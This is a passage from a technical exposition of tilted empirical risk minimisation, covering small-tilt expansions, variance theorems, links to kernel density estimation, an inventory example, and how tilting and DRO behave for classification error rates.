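Almost all the movement happens between tilts of −0.05 and 0.1. Such small tilts have a large effect because the losses run up to 64 at the mean. At t = 1 the numbers 0 and 11 each have half the weight. They share it because they tie for the largest loss at the midrange, and the weighted mean has to be 5.5.

For small t, the weights are approximately 1/N times 1 + t(ℓ_i − the mean loss). Putting them into the weighted mean gives the mean m plus t times the covariance between x and (x − m)². That covariance is the third central moment, the average of (x − m)³, so

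$$\theta_t\approx m+t\,m_3,\qquad m_3=\frac1N\sum_i(x_i-m)^3.$$

The third central moment, m₃, measures skewness. It is positive when the long tail is on the right, so a small positive tilt moves the solution right and a small negative tilt moves it left. Here m₃ is 93.6, and the formula predicts solutions of 3.94 at t = 0.01 and 2.06 at t = −0.01. The true values are 3.77 and 2.03. The inventory problem in the next section uses the version of this formula for general losses.

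If the data are symmetric, m₃ is zero and the mean and midrange are equal. The solution stays at this centre for every positive t, because the tilted risk is symmetric and convex, with its only minimum there. Average-case and worst-case training therefore give the same answer, however far the extreme values lie from the rest.

Skewness determines only the direction in which the solution first moves as the tilt t increases from zero. For example, a set containing −2 five times, 1 seven times and 3 once has mean 0 and midrange 0.5. Its third central moment, m₃, is −6/13, so a small positive tilt moves the solution left, away from the midrange. The solution moves less than 0.01 before it turns back, passes the mean again at about t = 0.083, and then approaches 0.5 as t increases further.

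### What the variance theorem guarantees

In the table of losses, the variance falls from 573 at the mean to 47 at the midrange. With squared loss, however, the variance for the thirteen numbers rises from 5.25 at the mean to 8.95 at the midrange, which contradicts the 2020 claim by Li and colleagues that it never rises with t.

In their narrower 2023 theorem, Li and colleagues fix the weights at the tilted weights of the solution for some tilt τ. They show that the variance computed with these fixed weights falls when t rises slightly above τ and the solution moves.

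For squared loss there is a short proof. Let V and M₃ be the variance and third central moment of the data under the tilted weights at the solution. Differentiating the weighted-mean equation with respect to t gives the speed at which the solution moves, M₃/(1 + 2tV). With the weights frozen, the variance of the losses changes by −4M₃ per unit of movement in θ. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(\text{weighted variance of the losses})=-\frac{4M_3^2}{1+2tV}.$$

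The denominator is half the curvature of the tilted risk, which is positive at any proper minimum, so the variance cannot increase. It can stay constant, however, because M₃ is zero for symmetric data. The theorem states that the variance strictly decreases, but its proof shows only that the variance does not increase.

At τ = 0, the weighted variance is the ordinary variance, and raising t to 0.001 lowers it from 573 to about 539 for the five numbers. The theorem covers only slight changes in t, so it does not compare tilts that are far apart. It also does not apply to the ordinary variance when τ is not 0, or to losses on new data.

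For the theorem, both papers assume a loss of the form A(θ) − θT(x) and give squared loss as an example. But (θ − x)² equals θ² − 2θx + x², and the x² term does not fit the form. Since this term does not depend on θ, dropping it leaves the ERM solution unchanged, but it makes a large difference to a tilted solution because the weights depend on the size of each loss. For the five numbers, minimising the largest value of θ² − 2θx gives θ = 0 instead of 5.5.

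The stronger claim of 2020 is correct for the papers' exact form with one parameter. Its proof fails with several parameters because it requires a product of three positive definite matrices to give a positive number, which does not always happen. For squared loss, the short proof above gives the 2023 conclusion without the assumed form.

### Negative tilts look for a peak

When t is negative, minimising the tilted risk means maximising

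$$\sum_i e^{-|t|(\theta-x_i)^2}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is a Gaussian *kernel density estimate*, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through data. It places a bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. The width of each bell, measured by its standard deviation, is called the *bandwidth*, and here it is

$$h=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2|t|}}.$$

The tilted solution at negative t is therefore at the highest peak of the estimated density. At t = −0.01 the bandwidth is 7.1, and the bells merge into one broad hump that reaches from the cluster to the 11. At t = −0.05 the bandwidth is 3.2, which is narrow enough to separate the cluster from the 11, and the highest peak is close to 1. With squared loss, the tilt of −2 that Li and colleagues used in 2020 corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.5 in the units of the data.

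As t falls further, the peak tends to 1, the repeated value. This goes beyond what the limiting objective can explain, since the smallest loss is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 11 alike. At a value that appears k times among N numbers, the tilted risk at a strongly negative t is approximately

$$\frac{\log(N/k)}{|t|}.$$

At t = −10, the tilted risk is 0.092 for the value 1 and 0.161 for each of the others. Both tend to zero as t falls further, but the risk for 1 remains lower at every finite t below −10. The min-min solutions are all the data points, while the tilted solutions converge to the mode, the most frequent value.

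Measurements on a continuous scale rarely repeat exactly. When no value repeats, the bells that overlap most belong to the two closest data points, and the solution ends at one of them, normally the one closer to a third point. If the list were 0, 1, 1.2, 2, 11, the solution would tend to 1.2, because 2 is nearer to 1.2 than 0 is to 1. This advantage is too small to matter in practice, because at t = −100 the peaks near 1 and 1.2 differ in height by about 10⁻²⁸, which double-precision arithmetic cannot detect.

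Which two points lie closest together is mostly an accident of the sample, so the limit of increasingly negative tilt is not useful. Moderate negative tilts are useful because many points contribute to the peak, which marks where the data are dense.

### One minimum becomes several

The simplest case of a split has two data points, −1 and +1. Their tilted risk is

$$R_t(\theta)=1+\theta^2+\frac1t\log\cosh(2t\theta),$$

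and its curvature at θ = 0 is 2 + 4t. For t above −1/2 the curvature is positive and 0 is the only minimum. At t = −1/2 it vanishes, and below that 0 becomes a local maximum with a minimum on either side. The two minima satisfy

$$\theta=\tanh(2|t|\theta).$$

The two minima separate quickly as t decreases, to ±0.66 at t = −0.6 and ±0.96 at t = −1, and tend to the data points. They are equally good by symmetry. Gradient descent that starts exactly at the mean stays there, although the mean is now worse than every point near it. From any other start, it goes to the minimum on the same side of the mean.

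For any list of numbers, the curvature is 2 + 4tV, where V is the variance of the data under the tilted weights. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the tilted risk stays convex as long as |t| is below 2 divided by the squared range. For −1 and +1 that limit is exactly 1/2. For the five numbers it is 2/121, about 0.017, and by t = −0.05 a second minimum has appeared near 10.5. By t = −4 there are four minima, one near each distinct value.

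With a Gaussian kernel, the number of peaks, and so of these minima, never falls as the bandwidth shrinks. *Multimode* (2018) cites this result from Silverman (1981). *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* shows that with many other kernels, which correspond to other losses, a narrower bandwidth can give fewer peaks.

Even data from a single bell curve produce many minima at strong negative tilts. *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators* (2024) shows that, for large samples from a standard normal distribution and large β = 2|t|, the expected number of peaks grows in proportion to √(β log β). Nearly all of them lie in the tails, where the data are sparse. In an illustration with 10,000 draws, the centre still has a single peak at tilts of −50 and −150, while small peaks multiply on either side. A search that starts near the centre is therefore much safer than one that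 starts at a random data point.

With squared loss, each round of the alternating method for negative tilts moves θ to the weighted mean of the data, a procedure statisticians call *mean shift*. At t = −0.05, one round takes θ from 3 to 1.22, and further rounds take it to 1.02. Starting from 11, the same method ends near 10.5. The method is unsafe for positive tilts. With the same five numbers, at t = 1 and θ = 3, nearly all the weight is on 11, so θ jumps there. Nearly all the weight is then on 0, so θ jumps back, and it keeps alternating between the two ends without ever reaching 5.5.

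### When the tilted risk is infinite

A finite list always has a largest loss, but the source of the data may not. Suppose the numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s². Replacing the average over examples with an expectation gives

$$R_t(\theta)=\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{1-2ts^2}-\frac{\log(1-2ts^2)}{2t}\qquad\text{for } t<\frac{1}{2s^2}.$$

For a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the tilted risk of squared loss is infinite at every θ once t reaches 1/(2s²). The factor e^{t(θ−x)²} then grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density falls, so the expectation diverges. The min-max limit as t → ∞ therefore exists only for the finite sample. Below the threshold, the solution is m at every tilt, positive or negative. For heavier-tailed distributions whose density falls only exponentially, the tilted risk is infinite at every positive t.

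The threshold leaves its mark on finite samples too. The largest squared deviation among N Gaussian numbers is roughly 2s² log N, and the tilted risk is at most (log N)/t below the largest loss. So at the centre it is at least about

$$\left(2s^2-\frac1t\right)\log N,$$

which keeps growing with N exactly when t is above 1/(2s²). Collecting more data then does not make the tilted risk settle down.

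The midrange of Gaussian data approaches m very slowly. Its variance is roughly π²s²/(24 log N), compared with s²/N for the mean. With a million numbers and s = 1, the typical error is about 0.17 for the midrange and 0.001 for the mean. But for a thousand numbers spread evenly over an interval, the midrange is about thirteen times as accurate as the mean, because the smallest and largest numbers lie very close to the ends of the interval. Whether a large positive tilt helps find a centre therefore depends on the tails of the data.

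Infinite expectations are a practical problem when data arrive one at a time. Tilting a single example's loss has no effect, so *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) drops the logarithm and minimises (1/t)e^{tℓ} for each new example. In expectation, this has the same minimisers as the tilted risk whenever both are finite. But the weights are no longer normalised, and Yıldırım and colleagues warn that they may explode for positive t. In a regression test with t = 0.5, they used a learning rate a hundred times smaller than for ERM. Smaller steps help with occasional large weights, but above the threshold the expected weight is infinite, and sooner or later an extreme example will cause a huge jump at any fixed learning rate.

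At negative t the weight never exceeds 1, so the tilted risk of a population is finite whenever its average loss is finite. But the average is harder to estimate from a sample at strong tilts. Aminian and colleagues bound the distance between the tilted risk of a sample of size N and the population's average loss. If the squared loss has a finite second moment, the bound shrinks as 1/√N, provided |t| shrinks at the same rate. At a fixed tilt, a term proportional to |t| remains no matter how large the sample is. Other terms contain a factor that grows exponentially with |t|, so strong negative tilts require far more data for the same guarantee.

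### Points in the plane

In two dimensions, the same problem is to choose one point to represent a set of points, with squared distance as the loss. The ERM solution is again the mean. The min-max solution is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses all the points. The English mathematician James Joseph Sylvester posed the problem of finding this circle in 1857. In higher dimensions, a ball replaces the circle.

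Unlike the mean, the centre of the smallest enclosing circle cannot be computed one coordinate at a time. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4), the mean is (2, 1.33) and the midranges of the two coordinates give (2, 2), but the circle is centred at (2, 1.5). The largest squared distance to any of the points is 6.25 from this centre, 7.11 from the mean and 8 from (2, 2). All three points lie on the circle, and in the limit their tilted weights are 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.375, the only weights whose weighted mean is the centre. Adding ten more points at (2, 1) would lower the mean to (2, 1.08) but would not change the circle.

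The centre is unique because the largest squared distance is a strictly convex function of the chosen point. There can be more than one centre if larger regions replace the points. In *The Log-Exponential Smoothing Technique and Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, An, Giles and colleagues (2013) look for the smallest ball that touches each of several convex sets. If the sets share more than one point, every shared point is at distance zero from all the sets and is therefore a min-max solution.

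An and colleagues solve the problem with a formula close to the tilted risk, with a smoothing parameter p in place of 1/t. They apply it to distances instead of squared distances. Because a distance is not differentiable at zero, they first replace each distance d with √(d² + p²). They also sum the exponentials instead of averaging them. Their approximation therefore lies above the largest distance, by at most p(1 + log m) for m sets, whereas the tilted risk lies below the largest loss. *An Efficient Inexact Newton-CG Algorithm for the Smallest Enclosing Ball Problem* (2015) uses the same kind of smoothing to enclose a set of balls in high dimensions.

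Using distances instead of squared distances doesn't change the min-max solution, since the furthest point is the same either way, but it does change the ERM solution. For the five numbers, the average distance is smallest at the median, so the path for positive tilts would start at 1 instead of 3 and still end at 5.5.

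## An inventory decision from thirty observations

The losses so far were all measured on the training data. On new data from the same source, the ERM solution need not be best, because it also fits the noise in its sample. A small tilt may do better, but it isn't obvious whether that tilt should be positive or negative.

A shop must order stock before it knows the day's demand. It pays 9 per unit, sells at 10 and throws away whatever is left. If it orders x units and customers want Y, its reward is 10·min(x, Y) − 9x, and its loss is minus the reward. This example comes from Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, where SAA (sample average approximation) is the optimisation researchers' name for ERM. Demand exceeds 250 with probability 0.9, by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 10. Otherwise it falls short of 250 by an exponentially distributed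 amount with mean 60. The shop doesn't know this distribution and has only 30 past demands to learn from.

An extra unit gains 1 if it sells and loses 9 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering only if it sells with probability above 0.9. The best order is therefore 250, which earns 190.9 on average. With 30 observations, any order between the third and fourth lowest demands is optimal under ERM, since 27 of the 30 demands exceed it. The min-max order is the lowest demand in the data, and the min-min order is the highest. Because the demand distribution is known here, we can compute each rule's expected reward on a new day.

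| Order | Expected reward on a new day |
|---|---|
| Lowest demand in the sample (min-max) | 132.9 |
| Third lowest (lower end of ERM) | 184.1 |
| Fourth lowest (upper end of ERM) | 188.5 |
| Sixth lowest | 189.9 |
| Highest (min-min) | −72.4 |
| Always 250 (the best possible) | 190.9 |

The worst-case and best-case orders are both bad, and the best-case order loses money. But ordering slightly more than ERM does improves on ERM. Demands are sparse just below 250 and crowded just above it, so an ERM order that comes out too low can be tens of units off, while one that comes out too high is usually off by one or two. Moving up a couple of places in the ranking of demands avoids most of the big errors and usually adds only small ones. A negative tilt does roughly this, because it gives less weight to days of low demand, when losses are large. A positive tilt lowers the order.

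Gotoh and colleagues found the same thing by simulation. They drew 5,000 datasets of 30 demands, computed optimistic and pessimistic orders of many strengths for each, and averaged the rewards on new data. ERM earned 189 and the best optimistic solution earned 193, while no pessimistic solution beat ERM. The 193 must be slightly too high, since no order can earn more than 190.9 on average. Sampling error in the evaluation may have raised both figures, but the comparison still agrees with the table.

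### One path through the ERM solution

Gotoh and colleagues use the penalised adversary (δ > 0) and ally (δ < 0) described earlier, with δ in place of t and any smooth divergence in place of KL. For smooth rewards with a single peak, they prove that the pessimistic and optimistic solutions near δ = 0 form one smooth path, which passes through the ERM solution. In terms of losses, the path starts out as

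$$\theta_t\approx\theta_0-t\,H^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\nabla\ell,\ell).$$

Here θ₀ is the ERM solution, H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the losses at θ₀, and the covariance is taken over the training examples.

The formula follows from the small-t expansion, in which the tilted risk is the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses. The gradient of the mean loss is zero at θ₀ and approximately H(θ − θ₀) nearby, and half the gradient of the variance is the covariance of ∇ℓ and ℓ. Setting the gradient of the tilted risk to zero gives the path.

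Gotoh and colleagues write the formula for rewards, without the minus sign, but it describes the same movement. Replacing each loss with the negative of a reward reverses the sign of the curvature but leaves the covariance unchanged, because both factors in the covariance change sign.

The simulation uses a chi-square penalty instead of KL. Every smooth divergence is approximately quadratic near equal weights, so divergences scaled to the same curvature give the adversary the same weights to first order. Results for chi-square therefore carry over to small tilts. The match is already rough at the best δ in the simulation, −0.0013. Compared with a day when everything sells, a day with demand 60 below an order of 250 has 0.46 times the weight under KL and about 0.28 times under chi-square.

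### Why a small step usually helps

Near its minimum, the expected loss on new data is roughly quadratic. A solution's excess loss therefore depends on its squared distance from the best θ, averaged over the datasets that could have been drawn. This average is the sum of the solution's squared bias and its variance.

A small δ shifts the solution by an amount proportional to δ, and the squared bias this creates costs something proportional to δ². It also changes the variance. The variance is of order 1/n for n observations, so the change is of order δ/n, and it can go either way. For small enough δ, a term in δ outweighs a term in δ², which leads Gotoh and colleagues to

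$$\text{change in expected reward}\;\approx\;\frac{\rho}{n}\,\delta-\frac{C}{2}\,\delta^2,\qquad C>0.$$

The best choice is δ = ρ/(nC), which gains ρ²/(2Cn²). The shop should be pessimistic if ρ is positive and optimistic if ρ is negative.

Besides the change in variance, ρ includes two smaller effects. ERM is biased in finite samples, and the shift can reduce or increase that bias. The shift may also move the solution to a place where the objective curves more or less sharply, so that the same scatter does more or less harm. For quadratic rewards both effects vanish, and ρ reflects only the change in variance.

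Squared loss on a list of numbers is such a case, and there the answer has a simple form. Let m be the mean of the source, s² its variance, and m₃ and m₄ its third and fourth central moments. As before, the tilted solution is roughly the sample mean plus t times the sample's third central moment. Working out the covariance of these two gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\theta_t-m)^2\;\approx\;\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{2t}{n}\,(m_4-3s^4)+t^2m_3^2.$$

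For a Gaussian source, m₄ equals 3s⁴, so a small tilt does not help in either direction. A negative tilt helps when the tails are heavier, and a positive tilt helps when they are lighter. ρ is zero for the Gaussian mean, which is an ordinary case, although Gotoh and colleagues expect it to be zero only in pathological ones.

The gains are small. For n exponentially distributed numbers with mean 1, the best tilt, −1.5/n, lowers the expected squared error of 1/n by 9/n². With a thousand numbers, the error falls by 0.9 per cent.

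### Lam's impossibility result

A day after the first version of that work appeared, Lam (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*. Lam studies the *regret* of a solution, which is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss any θ could achieve. Regret is random because it depends on which dataset was drawn.

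The result covers any family of training methods with a tuning parameter λ that gives ERM at λ = 0, provided that for large n and small λ the solution behaves like

$$\theta^*+\text{an average of }n\text{ independent random terms}+\lambda K,$$

where θ* is the best θ and K is a fixed, non-zero shift. Tilting fits this with λ = t. So do ridge penalties and many forms of DRO, though for a KL ball the square root of the radius plays the part of λ. Lam proves that if the number of parameters stays fixed and λ goes to zero as n grows, no choice of λ improves on ERM in the limit. The comparison takes in the whole distribution of n times the regret. Anyone who dislikes regret, and who dislikes uncertainty about it or is indifferent to it, will find ERM at least as good.

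With one parameter the reason is short. By the central limit theorem, for large n,

$$n\times\text{regret}\;\approx\;\frac{H}{2}\,\big(Y+\sqrt{n}\,\lambda K\big)^2,$$

where Y is Gaussian with mean zero and H is the curvature of the expected loss. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the second term disappears and the method performs like ERM. If λ shrinks more slowly, the second term grows without limit and the method is worse. That leaves λ = a/√n, for which the square becomes Y² + a²K² + 2aKY. The middle term is pure cost. The last one averages to zero even when Y² is known, because Y and −Y are equally likely, so it only adds variability.

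This is compatible with a gain in every finite sample. The best δ of Gotoh and colleagues is of order 1/n, which shrinks faster than 1/√n, so it falls in the case where Lam finds no difference in the limit. ERM's regret is also of order 1/n, so a saving of order 1/n² is negligible by comparison when n is large. Ignoring constants, at n = 1,000 the saving is 0.000001 and the regret is 0.001.

Lam adds that the saving is smaller than the noise. With λ of order 1/n, the cross term changes the regret on any one dataset by an amount of order n^(−3/2), or 0.00003 for n = 1,000, which Lam considers enough to obscure the saving. That is true of a single dataset, but the cross term raises regret as often as it lowers it, so someone who cares only about average regret still benefits very slightly.

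The condition that K is not zero matters because a small tilt causes no bias for symmetric data and squared loss. For data spread evenly between −1 and 1, a fixed tilt of 0.1 lowers the variance of the solution by about 8 per cent at any large sample size. Lam calls this kind of case inconclusive. To benefit from the tilt, one has to know that the source is symmetric and has light tails.

### Finding the right side from the data

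A real shop can't draw 5,000 datasets, so it has to estimate δ from the one it has. Gotoh and colleagues tried the *bootstrap*, which treats the observed data as the source and draws new datasets from them with replacement. For each of 500 independent datasets, they drew 50 bootstrap datasets and chose the δ with the highest estimated reward.

With 15 observations, the estimate had the right sign in 49 per cent of the trials, no better than chance. The estimates averaged 0.014, while the best value was −0.0016. With 30 observations, the sign was right in 88 per cent of them.

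I would expect most shops to do worse than that 88 per cent.

 

The demand density in this example jumps by a factor of 54 at exactly the best order, 250, so the expected reward curves much more sharply above 250 than below it. This violates the smoothness assumptions of both theories. Gotoh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail here, and take the agreement with their predictions as some evidence that the conclusions hold more widely.

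The jump also makes optimism look better than it usually would. In the smooth theory, the best δ halves when the data double, but here it went only from −0.0016 to −0.0013. For large n, ERM's average shortfall from the best possible reward is about 137/n, and raising the order by the best amount cuts it to about 22/n. Optimism's shortfall therefore stays about a sixth of ERM's however much data the shop collects. With a smooth demand distribution, this advantage would fade, and it would be harder to tell whether optimism helps or hurts.

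### What optimism costs

Gotoh and colleagues measure robustness by *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which the expected reward on the training data starts to fall when an adversary gets a little freedom to reweight them. With a suitably scaled smooth divergence, this rate is the variance of the rewards. Along the path, with one parameter, it changes as

$$\text{variance}(\delta)\;\approx\;\text{variance}(0)-\frac{2\delta}{H}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\nabla\ell,\ell)^2,$$

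where H is now the average curvature on the training data. A negative δ therefore raises the sensitivity and a positive δ lowers it, in proportion to δ, while the average reward on the training data falls only in proportion to δ². At the best optimistic δ, the shop gains something of order 1/n² in expected reward and pays with extra sensitivity of order 1/n. If it picks the optimistic side by mistake, it loses on both counts.

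Lam gives less weight to variance. If the shop uses the same order on many days, the variance of its mean reward shrinks with the number of days. This is a fair objection to variance as a measure of day-to-day risk. But if the demand data were unrepresentative, averaging over days does not reduce the resulting error, because it is the same every day.

Pessimism can also improve forecasts of the loss on new data. The lowest average loss on the training data is on average lower than any θ can achieve on new data, because training selects the θ that best fits that particular data. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, minimise a blend of the average loss and a worst-case expected loss, and show that under mild assumptions some blend makes the minimum correct on average. A positive tilt can also correct this bias. For squared loss and Gaussian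 data, the lowest average loss is too low by s²/n, and a tilt of 1/(ns²) cancels this to first order. The tilt makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't improve the solution, because no small tilt improves on the mean of Gaussian data.

### Guarantees for negative tilts

The theory above assumes well-behaved losses and small tilts. Aminian and colleagues allow much heavier tails and ask how far the tilted risk on n independent examples can be from the expected loss on new data. They assume a negative tilt, a finite list of candidate models and, for every candidate, the bound on the expectation of ℓ^(1+ε) described earlier. Leaving out constants, and with |t| small, their bound on the largest gap has three terms:

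$$|t|^{\varepsilon}+\frac{|t|^{(\varepsilon-1)/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{n|t|}.$$

The first term is the bias from tilting, and the other two come from sampling. A tilt of size n^(−1/(1+ε)) makes all three equal to n^(−ε/(1+ε)). With ε = 1 this is the 1/√n rate already mentioned. If ε can only be 1/2, the tilt should be of order n^(−2/3) and the error shrinks as n^(−1/3). The regret of the tilted solution is at most twice the largest gap. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, and a fine grid of parameter values extends the argument to continuous models.

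Aminian and colleagues obtain the faster rate n^(−ε) for the expected gap when models are chosen at random, with a KL penalty for departing from a fixed starting distribution. They also use their bounds to choose t from the data in simple regression experiments.

These results don't prove that a negative tilt beats ERM. An earlier bound for the ordinary average, by Cortes and co-workers, has the same rate apart from an extra factor of log n, and both bounds are only upper limits on the error. For smooth problems with a finite second moment, Lam also finds that a tilt of the suggested order, 1/√n, adds bias and variability. The resulting increase in error is of order 1/n, too small to show up in a bound of order 1/√n. But Lam's theorem requires the random terms in the solution to have finite variance, so with heavier tails a negative tilt may still beat ERM even in very large samples.

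## Classification judged by its error rate

A classifier's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, such as the share of messages that a spam filter puts in the wrong one of two classes. It is the average of the *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, whereas the shop's loss could take many values. With the 0–1 loss, every finite tilt ranks classifiers exactly as ERM does.

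If the error rate is p, a share p of the examples have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0. The average of e^{tℓ} is then 1 − p + pe^t, so

$$R_t=\frac1t\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{t}\right),\qquad \frac{dR_t}{dp}=\frac{e^t-1}{t\,(1-p+p\,e^t)}.$$

The derivative is positive for every nonzero t, because e^t − 1 has the same sign as t. A classifier with fewer errors therefore has a lower tilted risk, whether t is positive or negative and for any set of candidates.

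| t | Tilted risk at 10% errors | Tilted risk at 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| −1 | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.839 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 |

In the limits where t goes to positive or negative infinity, the tilted risk no longer ranks classifiers by error rate. Any classifier that makes an error has a largest loss of 1, so all candidates are min-max solutions unless one of them makes no errors. Nearly all candidates are also min-min solutions, because the smallest loss is 0 for any classifier that gets at least one example right. Gradually increasing or decreasing t still leads to the ERM solution, since that solution is best at every finite t.

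### Adversaries who reweight single examples

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for DRO. They measure the distance from equal weights by the average of f(Nq_i), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. These distances, called *f-divergences*, include the KL and chi-square divergences.

Their Theorem 1 compares classifiers by worst-case error rate within a ball of fixed positive radius. If a classifier's worst-case error rate is below 1, another classifier has a higher worst-case error rate exactly when it has a higher ordinary error rate. If a classifier's worst-case error rate is 1, every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error rate also has a worst-case error rate of 1. The theorem assumes the 0–1 loss and an adversary who can reweight every example separately, but it assumes nothing about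 the model. It holds both for a finite sample and for the distribution it was drawn from.

The proof relies on averaging. Suppose the adversary gives unequal weights to the misclassified examples. Replacing each of those weights with their average leaves the weighted error rate unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The same is true of the correctly classified examples. The adversary therefore only has to choose the total weight on the errors, and the largest total the ball allows depends only on the number of errors.

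Within a KL ball of radius 0.5, worst-case reweighting raises error rates of 10 and 20 per cent to 49.5 and 66.1 per cent. It can put all the weight on the errors once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the original error rate. That radius is 2.30 for the better classifier and 1.61 for the worse one, so above 2.30 both have a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent. Best-case reweighting can put all the weight on the correct answers at a radius of only log(1/(1 − p)), or 0.11 and 0.22, so optimistic optimisation stops distinguishing good classifiers from mediocre ones at a much smaller radius.

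CVaR behaves in the same way. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR of the 0–1 loss is the smaller of 1 and p/α. With α = 0.05, both classifiers have a CVaR of 1. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) extends the result to quantiles and several other criteria, and calls the phenomenon "criterion collapse".

Someone who tunes regularisation strength by worst-case error rate on held-out data, hoping for a more robust classifier, will therefore pick the setting with the lowest ordinary error rate, or one tied with it.

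### Training with a smooth loss

Gradient descent can't minimise the error rate directly, because a small change in θ usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero. Training uses a *surrogate loss* instead. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the model computes a score whose sign gives the predicted class. The score times the correct label is the *margin*, which is positive for a right answer. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is one such surrogate. It can take any positive value, so Theorem 1 no longer applies.

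Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues covers this case under strong assumptions. The model can be any function of the input, the true distribution is known, f is differentiable, and the surrogate loss is *classification-calibrated*, which roughly means that minimising its expected value at an input leads to predicting the most likely label. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses are all calibrated. The Bayes classifier always predicts the most likely label, and no classifier has a lower error rate. Under these assumptions, some DRO solution agrees with the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, and every DRO solution does so wherever the worst-case distribution has any weight. With KL and bounded losses, the tilted weights are never zero, so every DRO solution agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere.

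For tilting with the logistic loss, the solution has a simple form. At an input where the label is +1 with probability η, the tilted risk is lowest when the score is

$$s_t=\frac{1}{1+t}\,\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\qquad(t>-1).$$

At t = 0 this is the usual log-odds. Other tilts above −1 divide the log-odds by a positive number, which leaves the sign and the predicted class unchanged. At t = −1 and below, the best score is infinite, still in the direction of the likelier label. The tilt does change the model's confidence. If η is 0.9, the predicted probability is 0.9 at t = 0, 0.75 at t = 1 and 0.55 at t = 10. A tilted classifier can therefore have the lowest possible error rate and still give badly wrong probabilities.

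Every finite tilt gives the Bayes classifier, but the min-max limit, t → ∞, gives a classifier that abstains wherever both labels are possible. At such an input, only a score of zero keeps both possible losses from exceeding log 2, and a score of zero predicts neither label.

A model can have a good error rate without exactly minimising the tilted risk. Holland proves that, for positive tilts, convex calibrated losses and an unrestricted model, the error rate approaches its lowest possible value whenever the tilted risk does. The proof does not cover CVaR, which leaves out every loss below its threshold.

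### Robust training as ERM with a steeper loss

Theorem 3 applies to finite data and any model with a single real-valued output that gradient methods can train, including neural networks. It no longer assumes an unrestricted model or a known distribution. If θ* is a stationary point of the DRO objective (a point where its gradient is zero), it is also a stationary point of ERM with a different loss. The slope of this new loss is the old slope multiplied by a weight that never decreases as the old loss increases. Hu and colleagues call such a loss *steeper*. If the loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, θ* is a global minimum of both problems.

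This weight is the one the adversary gives to examples with that loss at θ*, so the new loss depends on the solution and is unknown before training. With a fixed tilt, the new loss is known in advance, because the tilted risk has the same minimisers as the average of e^{tℓ}/t, which is the objective of online tilting. Training is then ERM with the loss e^{tℓ}/t, whose slope is e^{tℓ} times the slope of ℓ. When ℓ is the logistic loss, the new loss equals (1 + e^(−margin))^t/t. At t = 1 this is the exponential loss plus a constant, and Hu and colleagues use the exponential loss as their example of one steeper than the logistic. At t = −1 it is minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training at t = −1 therefore minimises the average probability assigned to the wrong label, which is a smooth version of the error rate.

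Hu and colleagues also show that a steeper version of a convex, calibrated margin loss is convex and calibrated if the adversary's weight is positive at a score of zero, as it always is with KL. They conclude that robust training only replaces one surrogate loss with another, that the goal is still the best classifier for the training distribution, and that training becomes more sensitive to outliers.

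I find this last step less secure than Theorem 1, because calibration does not determine which classifier a restricted model will learn. Two calibrated losses can lead to different decision boundaries, and one boundary may be better after a shift.

Hu and colleagues point out that the conclusion is different for regression. Theorem 3 still holds, but people usually judge a regression by the loss it was trained on, so a steeper loss can give real robustness by that measure. For example, the mean and the midrange of a list of numbers are different answers, and each is best for its own criterion. Sensitivity to outliers remains a problem.

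### When the model is restricted

Holland gives an example in which both extremes choose the worse classifier. The only two candidates always make opposite predictions. The first is right on most of the data with a margin of 2 and wrong on the rest with a margin of −2a, where a is greater than 1. For example, a could be 2 and the first candidate could be right 90 per cent of the time.

| Candidate | Error rate | Average logistic loss | Largest | Smallest |
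|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.52 | 4.02 | 0.13 |
| Second | 90% | 1.92 | 2.13 | 0.02 |

The min-max and min-min solutions are both the second candidate, which is wrong nine times out of ten. The tilted risk ranks the candidates in the same order as the error rate only for tilts between about −20 and 1.1.

The example depends on the fixed size of the scores. If training could also multiply the scores by any positive or negative number, every finite tilt would choose the first candidate's predictions. For positive tilts, this is because all the losses equal log 2 when the multiplier is zero, so the tilted weights are equal and the gradient points the same way as in ERM. Since the tilted risk is convex in the multiplier, its minimum is then on the same side of zero as in ERM. With more parameters this argument fails, and a tilt can move the decision boundary.

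Holland also trained neural networks on four standard image datasets, with ten candidate settings for each method and five trials. Selecting the setting by validation accuracy gave a tilt of zero in every trial on every dataset. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all the methods. These networks could fit their training data almost perfectly, a case the next section discusses.

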